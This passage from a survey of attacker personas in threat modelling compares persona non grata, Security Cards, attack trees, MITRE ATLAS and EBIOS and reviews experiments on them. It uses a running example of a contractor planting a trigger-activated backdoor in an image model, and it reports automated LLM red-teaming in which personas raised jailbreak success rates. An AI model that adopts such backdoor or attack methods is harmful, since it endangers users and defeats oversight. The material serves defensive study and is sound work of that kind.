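The webinos team left out professional hackers backed by governments or organised crime. It recognised that they could be very dangerous, but accurate information about them was not generally available, and it did not want to build unrealistic models. This fits the method's aim, but it excludes the attackers with the most resources for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose. Microsoft's earlier scheme did include national interest as a motive.

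Court records have a similar bias, since they describe people who were caught. Careful attackers who have never been charged don't appear in them, so a persona built from convictions may be clumsier than the attackers a company faces.

In *Enhancing the construction of attacker personas in cybersecurity software designs*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Ilesanmi, Faily and colleagues (2024) ask whether the facts in case law are enough to build a persona. They take six headings from an existing method for profiling cybercriminals: the attacker's signature, method, motivation, capability and demographics, and the severity of the attack. They then see how far three cases, *McKinnon*, *Love* and *Needham*, fill in these headings. They also use American Legal Realism, a school of thought about how judges really reach decisions, to examine how a court arrives at "the facts".

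They describe the use of case law as novel, although Atzeni and colleagues had drawn on judgments and sentences thirteen years earlier. Their attention to how courts select facts is more original. A judgment records what the court needed to decide the case, which may not be what a security team needs to know. For example, Gary McKinnon and Lauri Love were both fighting extradition to the United States, and a court hearing an extradition case does not decide whether the accused is guilty. An analyst who treats the allegations as established facts about an attacker is therefore assuming something the court did not decide.

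### Mike and the persona non grata

Building Irwin took a lot of work, and many teams would not do it. Jane Cleland-Huang, then at DePaul University in Chicago, described a lighter form in 2014, the persona non grata (PnG). Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, a talk from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, reduces it to four headings:

1. **Motives.** Why does this person want to attack? Money, revenge, recognition and amusement are the suggested answers.
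2. **Goals.** What does the person want to do, and how do they plan to get away with it?
3. **Skills.** What can they do, and what else do they have, such as access to equipment or friends with the right expertise?
4. **Misuse cases.** What steps could they take to reach the goal?

Mead's example is Mike, who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority while working for a contractor. He left the contractor and applied for a job with the authority, which turned him down, and he now wants revenge on both. He wants to release raw sewage into parks and rivers and make it look like a series of malfunctions, so that the public blames the authority and the contractor. He knows the control computers and radio protocols and can get specialised equipment. In his sequence of misuse cases, he steals equipment from his former employer, uses it to pose as a legitimate control station,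 disables the alarms, and orders the pumps to release sewage.

Mike is based on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted of causing the release of sewage in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, in 2000. It helps to record the motive separately because an extortionist with Mike's skills would want the authority to know it was under attack, whereas Mike wants it to suspect faulty equipment. An authority that had thought about Mike might treat a run of unexplained pump failures as a possible attack and check who had recently left the contractor.

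But Mead wrote Mike's profile after the attack, when it was known which former worker had done it and how. A team in 1999 would have had to pick him out from everyone else who might resent a sewage authority. The template has no equivalent of Irwin's grounds and warrants, so readers can't tell from a profile whether the persona was based on a court case or invented.

Several teams can pool their personae non gratae. Mead describes a five-step procedure in which analysts list the concepts specific to the system, identify the targets, draw the ways of attacking each target, merge the individual threats into new personas, and remove duplicates. In her example of a group of drones, an angry engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, an activist and a famous hacker all target the lead drone. Their motives have little in common, but better protecting the lead drone's communications could thwart more than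 one of them.

### Cards, pruning and the hybrid method

A PnG exercise depends on participants thinking of the right attackers. Security Cards, a brainstorming aid from the University of Washington, are meant to help them consider a wider range. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) describes a deck of 42 cards in four groups: 9 on how an attack could affect people, 13 on the attacker's motives, 11 on resources and 9 on methods. Some cards cover ideas that a group of engineers might not think of, such as "desire or obsession" among the motives, "impunity" among the resources and "attack cover-up" among the methods.

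In 2018, the Software Engineering Institute combined the cards with personae non gratae in its Hybrid Threat Modeling Method. The team first agrees on definitions, names the business goal, and lists the assets and security goals. The brainstorming that follows should include at least users or buyers of the system, its developers, and security experts. They read cards from all four groups and sort the cards in each group by how relevant and risky they are for this system. Nobody may reject an idea at this point for being unlikely or illogical.

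During the session, the participants write down which people and assets an attack could harm, who might reasonably attack and why, and how they could do it. They also check the answers against each other by asking, for each attack vector, whether one of the personas could use it. If none could, they consider adding one who can. MushroomAI had no threat modellers, but if it had, this check would have led them to the missing accomplice, because someone has to put the trigger in front of a user's camera.

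Next, the team removes unlikely personas and those for whom it found no realistic way in, then writes out the misuse cases for the rest. It records each resulting threat in a template with seven entries: the actor, the purpose, the target, the action, the result, the severity (high, medium or low) and the type of threat, such as spoofing or denial of service. A formal risk assessment can then start from these records.

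Pruning saves time, but it is the step most likely to lose a real threat. A team can remove a persona because the attacker has no realistic way in or because the attacker is unlikely. The team can check the first by looking at the system, but the method offers no threshold or data for judging the second. BadMushroom has an excellent way in and a motive that many managers would call far-fetched, so a team could easily remove him as unlikely. It would be safer to remove only the attackers who have no way in and leave the unlikely ones for the risk assessment.

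Mead suggests testing the method on a system whose real threats are already known, to see whether pruning removes any of them. At the time of her talk, the institute had applied the method to one small example and was trying it on a medium-sized system.

### Putting the steps in order

The seven-entry template has a line for the attacker's action but none for when it happens or what has to happen first, so analysts use other tools for those details.

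Attack trees, which Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999, are among the oldest methods. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, and the branches below it break that goal into smaller ones until they reach single actions. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of the branches under an AND node. A threat model usually contains several trees, one for each goal.

For the mushroom app, the root might be "the app calls a death cap edible when the attacker wants it to". Below it would be an OR node, because the attacker could put a backdoor in the model or tamper with the finished app so that it displays the wrong name. The backdoor branch would be an AND node with three parts: getting the backdoor into the model, getting the model past the acceptance test, and getting the trigger into a user's photograph. Defenders can close this branch by blocking any one of the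 three parts, but the other branch stays open. Dridi and colleagues' roadmap follows only the backdoor branch. It shows what happens at every stage, but not what BadMushroom would have done if the manager had asked for the baseline model in March.

The tree loosely orders the steps, since the attacker must complete the lower ones before reaching the goal above them. It doesn't show how long each step takes or how long the defenders have to act. Shevchenko and colleagues add that the method assumes a lot of security expertise and gives no guidance on assessing the branches. In webinos, the personas partly made up for this, because the participants could ask whether Irwin would take a given step.

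MITRE's ATLAS uses stages instead of branches. It is a table in which each column is a tactic, meaning an aim the attacker has at some point in the attack, and lists techniques for achieving it. The columns run roughly from reconnaissance and gathering resources, through getting into the system and staying there, to stealing information and the final impact. MITRE took most of them from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It added one for gaining access to an AI model and another for staging the attack, which covers preparations such as building a backdoor and checking that it works. An attacker can skip columns or return to earlier ones.

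BadMushroom skips several ATLAS stages, including the break-in, and most of his work is staging. A company that had set up its monitoring around the break-in would have nothing to detect. ATLAS is a good checklist for scenario writers, who can go through its columns and check whether any missing stage was overlooked or the attacker doesn't need it. But the columns don't include dates, and the techniques aren't tied to particular attackers.

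EBIOS Risk Manager, which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published in 2018, links attackers to attack steps more directly. In the first of its five workshops, participants set the scope and check basic security measures. In the second, they pair each possible source of risk, such as a competitor, with the objective it might pursue. In the third, they write strategic scenarios, which trace how that source could reach its objective through the organisation's suppliers, partners and customers, and they rate how severe the consequences would be. In the fourth, they write operational scenarios, which give the technical steps along each route, and they rate how likely these are to succeed. In the last, they decide what to do about the risks.

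In the second workshop, participants analysing the mushroom app would have to choose an objective for the attacker, a choice that Dridi and colleagues avoided. "A hostile developer" is not enough, because each source of risk needs an objective. If the participants chose a rival company that wanted to destroy MushroomAI's reputation, the strategic scenario would run from the rival to the contractor's lead developer, then to the model and the public. The operational scenario would cover the altered labels, the training, the delivery and the trigger.

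Separating the two kinds of scenario lets managers and engineers each write only the part they know about. Managers know which suppliers the company depends on and what a scandal would cost, while engineers know whether anyone would notice the altered labels.

### The adversary in machine-learning research

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning seldom write about people at all. They specify an adversary, which is a list of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give one of the fullest versions. (The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey.) In their notation a threat model is a set of seven entries:

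$$\mathrm{TM} = (\mathrm{Obj}, \mathrm{Role}, \mathrm{Cap}, \mathrm{Opt}, K_M, I, K_D).$$

The table explains the entries. The last column applies them to BadMushroom and is not part of their paper.

| Entry | Possible values | BadMushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (Obj) | A type of attack, such as evasion, a backdoor or model theft | Backdoor |
| Role | Data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, trainer, model owner, service provider or client | Data provider and trainer |
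| Capability (Cap) | "Honest but curious" (does the job properly but uses whatever is visible) or malicious | Malicious |
| Optimisation (Opt) | Adapts the attack to the model's earlier answers, or does not | The story does not say |
| Knowledge of the model ($K_M$) | From no access to full knowledge of the parameters and training | Full |
| Interaction ($I$) | No queries, one, a fixed number or unlimited | Unlimited |
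| Knowledge of data ($K_D$) | How far the attacker's data overlap with the training data, and whether the attacker knows the right answers | Complete overlap, answers known |

This is far more exact than a persona. Mike's profile mentions "extensive knowledge", which is vague, whereas a researcher can test an attack limited to a single query to the model. Two laboratories can run the same attack under the same assumptions and compare results. To check that the scheme was general enough, Duddu and colleagues used it to describe adversaries from several hundred published attacks.

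But the scheme has no entry for motive. A rival company, a murderer and a blackmailer would all have the same seven entries if each had placed a developer in the outsourced team. The scheme also doesn't record the adversary's employer, deadline or fear of prison, or the eight months between delivery and the first death. These omissions don't matter in an experiment on whether a backdoor works, but a company needs the missing information to decide whether to check a contractor's references or how long to keep its training records.

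#### Attackers who help each other

Duddu and colleagues focus mainly on collusion, where one attacker carries out an attack and another uses the result. For example, an attacker trying to fool a model may send it thousands of queries and throw most of the answers away. Someone who wanted to copy the model could use those answers, so the two could split the cost of the queries, or one could sell the answers to the other.

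To predict which attacks will combine, security teams list what each attack changes or reveals and what it needs. If one attack increases something that another depends on, the attackers could collude. If it reduces that thing, they have little reason to cooperate.

In one experiment, an attacker tried to infer the proportion of men in the photographs used to train a model. The attacker trained many substitute models on different mixtures of photographs and learned how their outputs differed. The task was to distinguish a training set with 45 per cent of one sex from one with 55 per cent. An attacker who trained the substitutes independently succeeded only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When a partner who had copied the target model supplied the substitutes, the success rate rose to 98 or 99 per cent, depending on whether the copies had the same design as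 the target. The lone attacker's results varied a lot between runs, but not enough to explain the improvement.

Another experiment tested a prediction that if one attacker poisoned a model, another would find it harder to copy. The results supported this. On one set of images, copies of a clean model agreed with the original 67 per cent of the time, and copies of a poisoned model only 40 per cent. But the poisoning also cut the original model's accuracy from 62 to 34 per cent. A model that poor would fail almost any acceptance test, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who, like BadMushroom, has to keep the customer satisfied.

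The framework also covers attackers who need no partner. Someone who already has full knowledge of a model gains nothing from a colleague who can copy it. Scenario writers could apply the same test by asking what each character lacks and who could supply it.

BadMushroom's accomplice does not fit any of the eight roles in the published scheme. The closest is the client, who sends inputs to the model, but in the story the victim does that. The accomplice only touches a mushroom in the woods and never uses the app. Duddu and colleagues designed the list so that others could add roles, and a useful addition for models that process images of the physical world would be "someone who can alter what the camera sees". Writing a persona makes this gap easier to spot because the writer has to describe what the accomplice does, and none of it involves a computer.

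### Shostack's objection to starting from attackers

Shostack, who published Microsoft's personas in his textbook, advises most teams against this approach. *Attacker-Centric Thinking in Security* (Moeckel, 2020) summarises his argument that most security professionals cannot model threats well from a loose list of attackers, or by trying to think like someone they know almost nothing about, and that the attempt may bring in their own biases. A review of the textbook, IAPP's *Threat Modeling Designing for Security*, quotes his warning that thinking like an attacker "may lead you to focus on the wrong threats".

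Microsoft had advised its developers to think like an attacker, but later concluded that this advice "was meaningless to many people", according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008). The same passage suggests asking security experts to think like a professional chef, to show them how the instruction feels. Someone who has never run a kitchen wouldn't know the order in which to start the dishes.

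Shostack also argues that knowing an attacker's goals is much less useful for finding a product's weaknesses than knowing a user's goals is for deciding what to build. Cooper's personas help designers choose features that let people reach their goals. Attackers have goals too, such as gaining administrator access, but they seldom reach them by using the features as the designer intended.

The procedure behind Irwin answers the first of these arguments fairly well. The analysts start from what courts and acquaintances said about real thieves, so they do not have to imagine how a thief thinks, and anyone who suspects bias can inspect the grounds for each claim. Shostack largely concedes this. He writes that teams willing to follow a research process like Cooper's may have more success with attackers, and suggests that they might persuade some attackers to be interviewed. But he doubts whether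 many teams will do the work. He included the ready-made lists partly so that readers could try the approach quickly and "fail faster" if it did not work.

Evidence about attackers does not answer the argument about features. The webinos team could have collected 200 facts about Irwin instead of 23 and still not known which part of its software had a flaw, because finding that out requires studying the software. The reply also works only where evidence exists. To ground BadMushroom in the same way, a team would probably have to use cases of disloyal contractors in ordinary software and argue in the warrant that people who sabotage models behave similarly.

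Moeckel's interviews suggest a narrower use for profiling attackers. She spoke to twelve senior staff in security, fraud and risk at one large European bank, where she also worked. Almost all mentioned some basic profiling, but they generally found it more helpful for strategy than for predicting particular attacks. One risk manager cared about attackers' tools and techniques, not who they were. The threat intelligence staff usually worked with groups rather than individuals, and a fraud manager said he realistically had no time to think about attackers day to day.

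Two of the interviewees, however, brought up the attacker's determination, which lists of tools leave out. They thought state-backed attackers would go further than professional criminals because they would have more resources and less fear of prosecution. The bank's security executive thought an organisation facing a powerful state might do better to focus on limiting the damage than on keeping the attacker out. To decide this, the bank would need to assess state-backed attackers, whom the webinos team had left out for lack of data.

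## Experiments comparing personas with other threat-modelling methods

Experiments can test part of Shostack's argument against starting from attackers. If thinking about attackers leads a team to the wrong threats, teams using personas should report fewer of the right ones than teams using another method on the same system. The Software Engineering Institute made this comparison in 2015 and 2016, with more than 250 participants.

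### The institute's comparison of three methods

Mead describes the participants as a mixture of novices, practitioners who had returned to study, and working professionals. They worked in teams on two systems of interest to the US Department of Defense, a drone and an aircraft maintenance application. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another and applied it to the other system. Because each team tried two methods in this within-subjects design, a talented team would not improve the results of only one. However, teams knew more about threat modelling the second time, so a method that most teams learned second would have an advantage.

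The methods were persona non grata (PnG), Security Cards and a light version of STRIDE that the institute adopted from the Ford Motor Company. Professionals had identified threats separately, and the main measure was how many of their threat types the teams found. The institute also looked at consistency, meaning how likely any one team was to report a threat that its method could find.

The results cover 13 STRIDE teams, 23 Security Cards teams and 17 PnG teams. Together, the Security Cards teams found the most types of threat, but their results varied a lot from team to team, as did those of the STRIDE teams. The PnG teams agreed most and had the narrowest focus. With some methods, no team reported certain types of threat, and no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats.

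*Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems* (Shevchenko, Frye and Woody, 2018), a white paper from the same institute, reports similar findings and also covers false positives. PnG produces few false positives but tends to detect only a certain subset of threat types. Security Cards can help a team identify almost every type but produce many false positives, and the white paper recommends them for unusual situations. It also rates PnG as easy to learn and less laborious than STRIDE.

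Some of the items counted as false positives may be real threats that the professionals missed. Mead warns that items outside the professionals' list "may be false positives or just unusual", and a method designed to make people think of unusual threats will produce more of these items than one that keeps them to familiar threats. For example, if a team had suggested in 2015 that a contractor could train hidden behaviour into a model, two years before Gu and colleagues published their backdoor attack, the idea might well have been marked as an error.

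The number of teams may also matter. Suppose a type counts as found once any team has reported it, and each team has a probability $p$ of noticing it. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent teams reports it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each team has a probability $p$ = 5 per cent of finding an obscure threat, the chance that at least one team finds it is 49 per cent with 13 teams, 58 per cent with 17 and 69 per cent with 23. Security Cards had the most teams, so some of its wider coverage could be luck. Rare finds would also make its teams look less consistent, since most teams would have missed each one. The comparison may be a little unfair to STRIDE too, which is meant for a slightly later stage of a project, when the team can draw a data-flow diagram.

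Even with these reservations, the result only partly supports Shostack. Different teams using personas found much the same valid threats and missed others, but the personas did not lead them to pursue imaginary threats.

### Why a focus on attackers narrows the search

The study did not test what caused this pattern, but the method itself may explain it. If ten teams had to invent people who might harm MushroomAI, most would probably think of a disgruntled developer and a rival company, since both have an obvious motive and an obvious target. The teams would therefore produce similar lists without talking to each other.

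The template also filters out weak ideas. Each threat has to serve an attacker's goal and be within that attacker's skills, and the misuse cases have to lead from the attacker's starting point to the goal. A team that writes this down will often notice when an attack makes no sense, which would explain the low number of false positives.

But a threat that no character wants or thinks of never reaches the filter. Trail of Bits, for example, warned about manipulated model files. A STRIDE analyst would examine the loading of model files because it is on the diagram, whether or not anyone had imagined an attacker, while a PnG team would examine it only if one of its characters attacked that way.

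Agreement between teams is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Teams may agree because the method reliably guides them to what matters, or only because they share the same stereotypes of attackers. The angry engineer and the famous hacker in Mead's drone example, for instance, resemble common film characters.

Consistency is still useful to a company that runs only one session. Suppose a system has ten valid threats, and with one method every team reports the same three, while with another each team reports three at random. A single team finds 30 per cent either way, but a company using the consistent method can learn from other people's experience which seven threats the method tends to miss, and look for those in another way. A company with five teams would find many more of the threats with the inconsistent method.

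### Pooling personas from a crowd

The institute's next study, in 2016 and 2017, examined what happens when many teams pool their personas. *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (Spears, with Mead, Cleland-Huang and three other co-authors, 2017) describes the study as a proof of concept. Working in teams of three or four, 108 students from introductory information security courses wrote personae non gratae for a drone-based rescue system. The researchers then used machine learning and diagrams to merge overlapping personas into one set, following the five steps described earlier.

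Mead's chart of the students' output appears to class 323 items as valid threats and 182 as something else, which would make 64 per cent valid. The 182 include entries that combined several misuse cases, entries that did not amount to a single misuse case, and some that were not security threats, so their share is not a false positive rate. An editor could fix many of the badly written entries by splitting or completing them.

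Mead acknowledges that there was only one case study, that the participants were information systems students who were not necessarily IT professionals, and that the one example of merging had no quantitative evaluation. The study shows that people can merge a large set of personas into a tidier one, but it does not compare the merged set with a professional list, so it cannot show whether coverage improved.

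Merging the teams' lists removes duplicates but cannot add a threat that nobody wrote down, so it may not be enough to repair the narrowness. Pooling works well when teams miss different things. By the formula above, if each team has a 5 per cent chance of noticing an obscure threat, at least one of 27 teams would notice it about 75 per cent of the time. But if the method steers everyone away from a type of threat, each team's chance $p$ is close to zero, and adding teams hardly helps. The PnG teams' results were consistent, which suggests that many of their omissions were of this kind.

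A more varied group might do better than a larger one. Lawyers, mushroom foragers and people who handle customer complaints would probably invent different attackers than a class of security students would. Another option is to change the method, as the institute did when it combined the cards with PnG. Mead expected the combination to give a more consistent and complete view of threats. Shevchenko, Frye and Woody call the study of the hybrid method inconclusive, although a table in the same white paper lists the method as producing consistent results.

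### STRIDE against its own checklist

People using other methods can also miss most of the threats. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well 57 master's students at KU Leuven in Belgium applied STRIDE to a newspaper's digital publishing system. The students had three lectures, about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of threats arranged in trees. The study covered teams from three successive years, and those in the first two years spent an average of 25 hours each.

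In those two years, ten teams on average reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. About 19 per cent of the threats they reported were wrong, and they missed 64 per cent of those they should have found. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. They did slightly worse, with 24 per cent of reported threats wrong and 69 per cent of real threats missed.

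Individual teams' results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and overlooked only 2, though it also reported 15 incorrect ones, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. The number of correct threats had no clear relation to the hours spent. The institute also saw great variability among its own STRIDE teams.

These percentages cannot be compared with the institute's results to rank the methods, because Scandariato and colleagues had no group using another method and took their reference list from STRIDE's own catalogue. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in one of the trees and applied to the system. The students had the same catalogue and could have worked through it line by line, but they still overlooked nearly two-thirds of the threats on the reference list. Attacks absent from the catalogue could not count as correct, so the study did not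 measure how well STRIDE handles new kinds of attack.

The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and in discussions at their final exams they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Scandariato and colleagues recommend that training stress overlooked threats to prevent overconfidence. A persona exercise could create the same overconfidence, perhaps more of it, because a convincing story about BadMushroom feels complete in a way that a half-finished checklist doesn't.

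Many of the incorrect threats were vague or unrealistic, and their scenarios did not show how the attack would work. The students had written every threat as a misuse case, which asks for a sequence of steps, so asking for steps is evidently not enough to get feasible ones.

Earlier experiments that Scandariato and colleagues review have similar limits. One compared attack trees with misuse cases among 63 students. The students may have identified more threats with attack trees, but nobody checked whether those threats were correct. A method could therefore produce a higher count by encouraging people to write down anything that came to mind.

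### Personas in automated red-teaming

Researchers working on AI systems have tested personas mainly in red-teaming, which means attacking a system with hostile inputs to find harmful behaviour before release. In automated red-teaming, one language model rewrites a stock of test requests, the target model answers them, and another model judges whether each answer is unsafe. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a persona to the rewriting model's instructions and compared the results with those of RainbowPlus, an existing tool that varies the type of harm and the style of attack but not the person supposedly asking.

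Two of the four handwritten personas, the political strategist and the historical revisionist, are "experts" with a motive and the skills to pursue it, so they resemble attacker personas. The other two, the stay-at-home mother and the yoga instructor, are ordinary users described mostly through their background and daily lives. In other conditions, a language model generated new personas to suit each request and kept a new one if its score for fit was at least as high as the old one's.

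With GPT-4o as the target, the baseline succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts, the two ordinary users in 13 per cent each, and the historical revisionist in 28 per cent. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. The table gives the averages over all six. A higher diversity score means the rewritten requests shared fewer words.

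| Persona | Successful attacks (%) | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.3 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 21.0 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0 | 0.670 |
| Generated experts, without the baseline's categories | 19.0 | 0.510 |
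| Generated ordinary users, without the baseline's categories | 14.2 | 0.535 |

Both hand-written experts raised the success rate and lowered diversity. This resembles the results of the PnG teams, whose focus on particular attackers worked well over a narrow range. Generating a new expert for each request avoided most of this trade-off. Both hand-written ordinary users did worse than using no persona, and so did generated users without the baseline's categories. These shortfalls are only one or two percentage points and might not appear in a second run, but they do show that adding a persona doesn't guarantee improvement.

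The experts' advantage was much larger, and it held on average across models from several companies. The GPT-4o figures are the same in both papers, so the new evidence comes from the other five models. All six target models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may respond differently. GPT-4o was also both the rewriter and the judge, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that such judges are imperfect.

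Deng and colleagues suggest that explicit motives and objectives make attacks more successful, while details such as age, job and family situation make them more diverse. If that were right, it would be evidence for recording the motive separately. But the expert personas differ from the ordinary users in their manipulative skills and useful contacts as well as their motives, and the historical revisionist's approach overlaps with a style of attack already in the baseline. To isolate the effect of motive, the researchers would have to compare two versions of the same strategist, with the same skills, and remove the reason for using them from only one.

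The diversity score is also a poor measure of coverage, because it compares words. A hundred requests could use very different vocabulary and still probe for the same weakness. A security team would want to know how many distinct kinds of failure each persona exposed.

#### What eleven practitioners did with personas

The 2026 paper also includes a study of 11 industry practitioners who evaluate or attack AI systems. Participants first rewrote requests by hand, then saw the baseline tool's categories, and finally wrote their own personas in an interactive version of the system. All but one wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually with hobbies and personal background. When writing in the third person, they concentrated on skills and expertise and were more willing to push towards harmful content. One participant said that writing "I" felt too close.

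Participants who edited the requests more after the system had applied a persona tended to have more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (−0.68). The second correlation may only mean that people short of ideas kept starting again, and eleven participants are too few to tell. Still, the results fit the suspicion that adding personas helps less than working out carefully what each attacker could do.

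The participants always used personas last, after practising the other approaches, so the study cannot separate the value of personas from the value of practice. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a controlled experiment with a larger sample in which the order varies.

#### Stereotypes

Both papers warn that the personas can be stereotypical. One practitioner noticed that most of the requests sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than like a member of it. The 2026 paper also raises the ethical concern that testers may come to treat marginalised identities as convenient ways to attack a model. Deng and colleagues stress that their results do not show which groups make effective attackers. They ask testers to report failed personas as well as successful ones, to review who is in the collection and how it portrays them, and to involve people from the communities concerned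 when the stakes are high.

They also advise basing a persona on circumstances and experiences instead of group stereotypes. This is sound advice for threat modellers as well. A contractor's access to the training data and a dispute over an unpaid invoice suggest specific checks, whereas the contractor's nationality mostly invites prejudice.

### Simulated users

A scenario needs victims as well as attackers, and a team might use a language model to simulate them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested how closely such simulations match real people, using twelve models to try to reproduce 30 results from 15 published studies of human participants. The results covered people's attitudes, their behaviour and the relationships between the two. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 100,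 and larger and newer models did not reliably do better.

Even these scores look better than they are for behaviour. Each of those tests compares how often simulated people act in a certain way under two conditions, for example how often they disclose something on a casual website and on a formal one. If $r$ is the ratio of the two rates, the score as a fraction of 1 is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,r, & 0 < r \le 1 \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{\ln r}{\ln 100}, & 1 < r \le 100. \end{cases}$$

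A simulation in which the condition made no difference has $r = 1$ and scores 50. Personas with only basic demographic details scored an average of 56 on the behaviour tests. The formula also gives a higher score to a larger effect, even when it exceeds the effect in the human study, so a model that exaggerates the effect can outscore a more accurate one.

Li and colleagues compared four ways of writing the personas, from a list of demographic details to a life story tailored to the situation under test. The tailored personas gave the best results on behaviour, though only by about two points, and the worst on attitudes. In one test, 759 simulated people said how often they destroyed personal documents before throwing them away. Personas with a general attitude to security gave varied answers, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. With tailored personas, 754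 of the 759 gave the same extreme answer.

The tailored descriptions had in effect supplied the model's answers. People who write attack scenarios run the same risk when they design a victim to fit the plot. The user of the mushroom app is written only to trust it, and so eats the mushroom. Real users might show the mushroom to a friend first or photograph it again from another side, but a language model told only that the user trusts the app would be unlikely to suggest either. Li and colleagues did not simulate attackers, so their scores don't measure how well a model would play BadMushroom.

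### Finding threats and preventing harm

None of these experiments compared attacker personas with other methods for planning the defence of an AI system, which is the comparison that would matter most for the mushroom app. The Software Engineering Institute gave people attacker personas, but the systems they analysed were a drone and a maintenance application. Deng and colleagues studied AI models, but they used personas to guide the wording of attacks rather than to help anyone plan a defence. No team in either study worked from a dated roadmap.

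A suitable experiment would not be hard to design. Several teams could receive the documentation for an outsourced image-recognition project. A third would use STRIDE, a third personas, and a third personas and a dated roadmap. Experts who had not seen the teams' answers would prepare the reference list. The roadmap would have proved useful if, for instance, the teams that used it noticed more often than the others that a clean copy of the dataset existed in March and that the customer should ask for it.

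Even that experiment would measure only what the teams wrote down. Coverage, consistency and false positives count every threat equally, so a team that finds only the one flaw likely to kill someone scores lower than a team that finds five minor flaws. Severity ratings could correct for this, but none of these studies followed a project long enough to show whether its developers acted on the threats or whether the finished system suffered fewer successful attacks.

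Two results relate a little more directly to defence. In the third year of the STRIDE study, Scandariato and colleagues compared the security requirements that four teams wrote before and after the analysis. Beforehand, the teams assumed that some way of verifying users' identities was in place. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted connections and monitoring of suspicious logins. The requirements had clearly improved, but because every team used STRIDE, the improvement might have come from looking at the same system a second time.

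The other result comes from an experiment with 33 students that Scandariato and colleagues summarise. It compared misuse cases with an extended version that ties each case to the structure of the system. Students found the same number of threats with both versions, but identified significantly more ways to counter them with the extended one, a benefit that counting only threats would have missed.

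## Experiments on predicting adversaries and judging stories

The use of attack stories rests on the assumptions that imagining an attacker helps a team predict what a real one would do, and that a detailed sequence of events helps the team judge how likely an attack is. Studies that count threats don't test these assumptions. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested both, though mostly on wage disputes, wars and cars that won't start.

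### Thinking about a role and playing it

*Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Across nine real conflicts, participants considered how each party would see the situation, then predicted what the parties would decide. A group of 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, got 31 per cent of their 101 forecasts right. A group of 103 second-year organisational behaviour students got 33 per cent of their 107 forecasts right. Guessing would have scored 28 per cent. With only about 100 forecasts per group, differences this small could easily be due to luck.

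Other novices role-played the people in the same conflicts and interacted until they reached a decision. According to *Role Thinking*, these decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

Green (2002) had earlier found a similar gap in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, which compared role-playing with unaided judgement and with the forecasts of game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically. Across six conflicts, the role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided participants 28 per cent. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of a kind that game theorists prefer and dropped one in which the parties did not interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for these eight conflicts.

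| Conflict | Guessing | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Students playing the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company's takeover bid | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
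| Managers divided over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's grievance about her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in every row, although fewer than half of their forecasts were right for the artists and the takeover. Combining the role-players' forecasts for each conflict gave the right answer in seven of the eight. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be. Their median guess was higher for game theorists (50 per cent) than for role-playing novices (40 per cent).

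Expertise and effort made little difference. Game theorists with less than five years' experience got 38 per cent right, and those with more got 29 per cent. Those who spent longer on a forecast did no better. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) likewise found that experts using unaided judgement were little better than novices.

People playing a role can also behave in ways they did not expect. Before a reorganisation of New Zealand's electricity market, executives at the generating company Contact Energy played the managers of competing firms in simulated trading. Their behaviour contradicted their beliefs about how the market would work, so they ignored the results. One of the company's general managers later told Green that the simulation had been accurate and that ignoring it had cost them.

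Nearly all of this evidence comes from two researchers, Green and Armstrong. Armstrong reviewed Green's first experiment favourably in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), but he had been studying role-playing since the 1980s and became Green's co-author. He did call for a replication by someone who expected game theory to do well.

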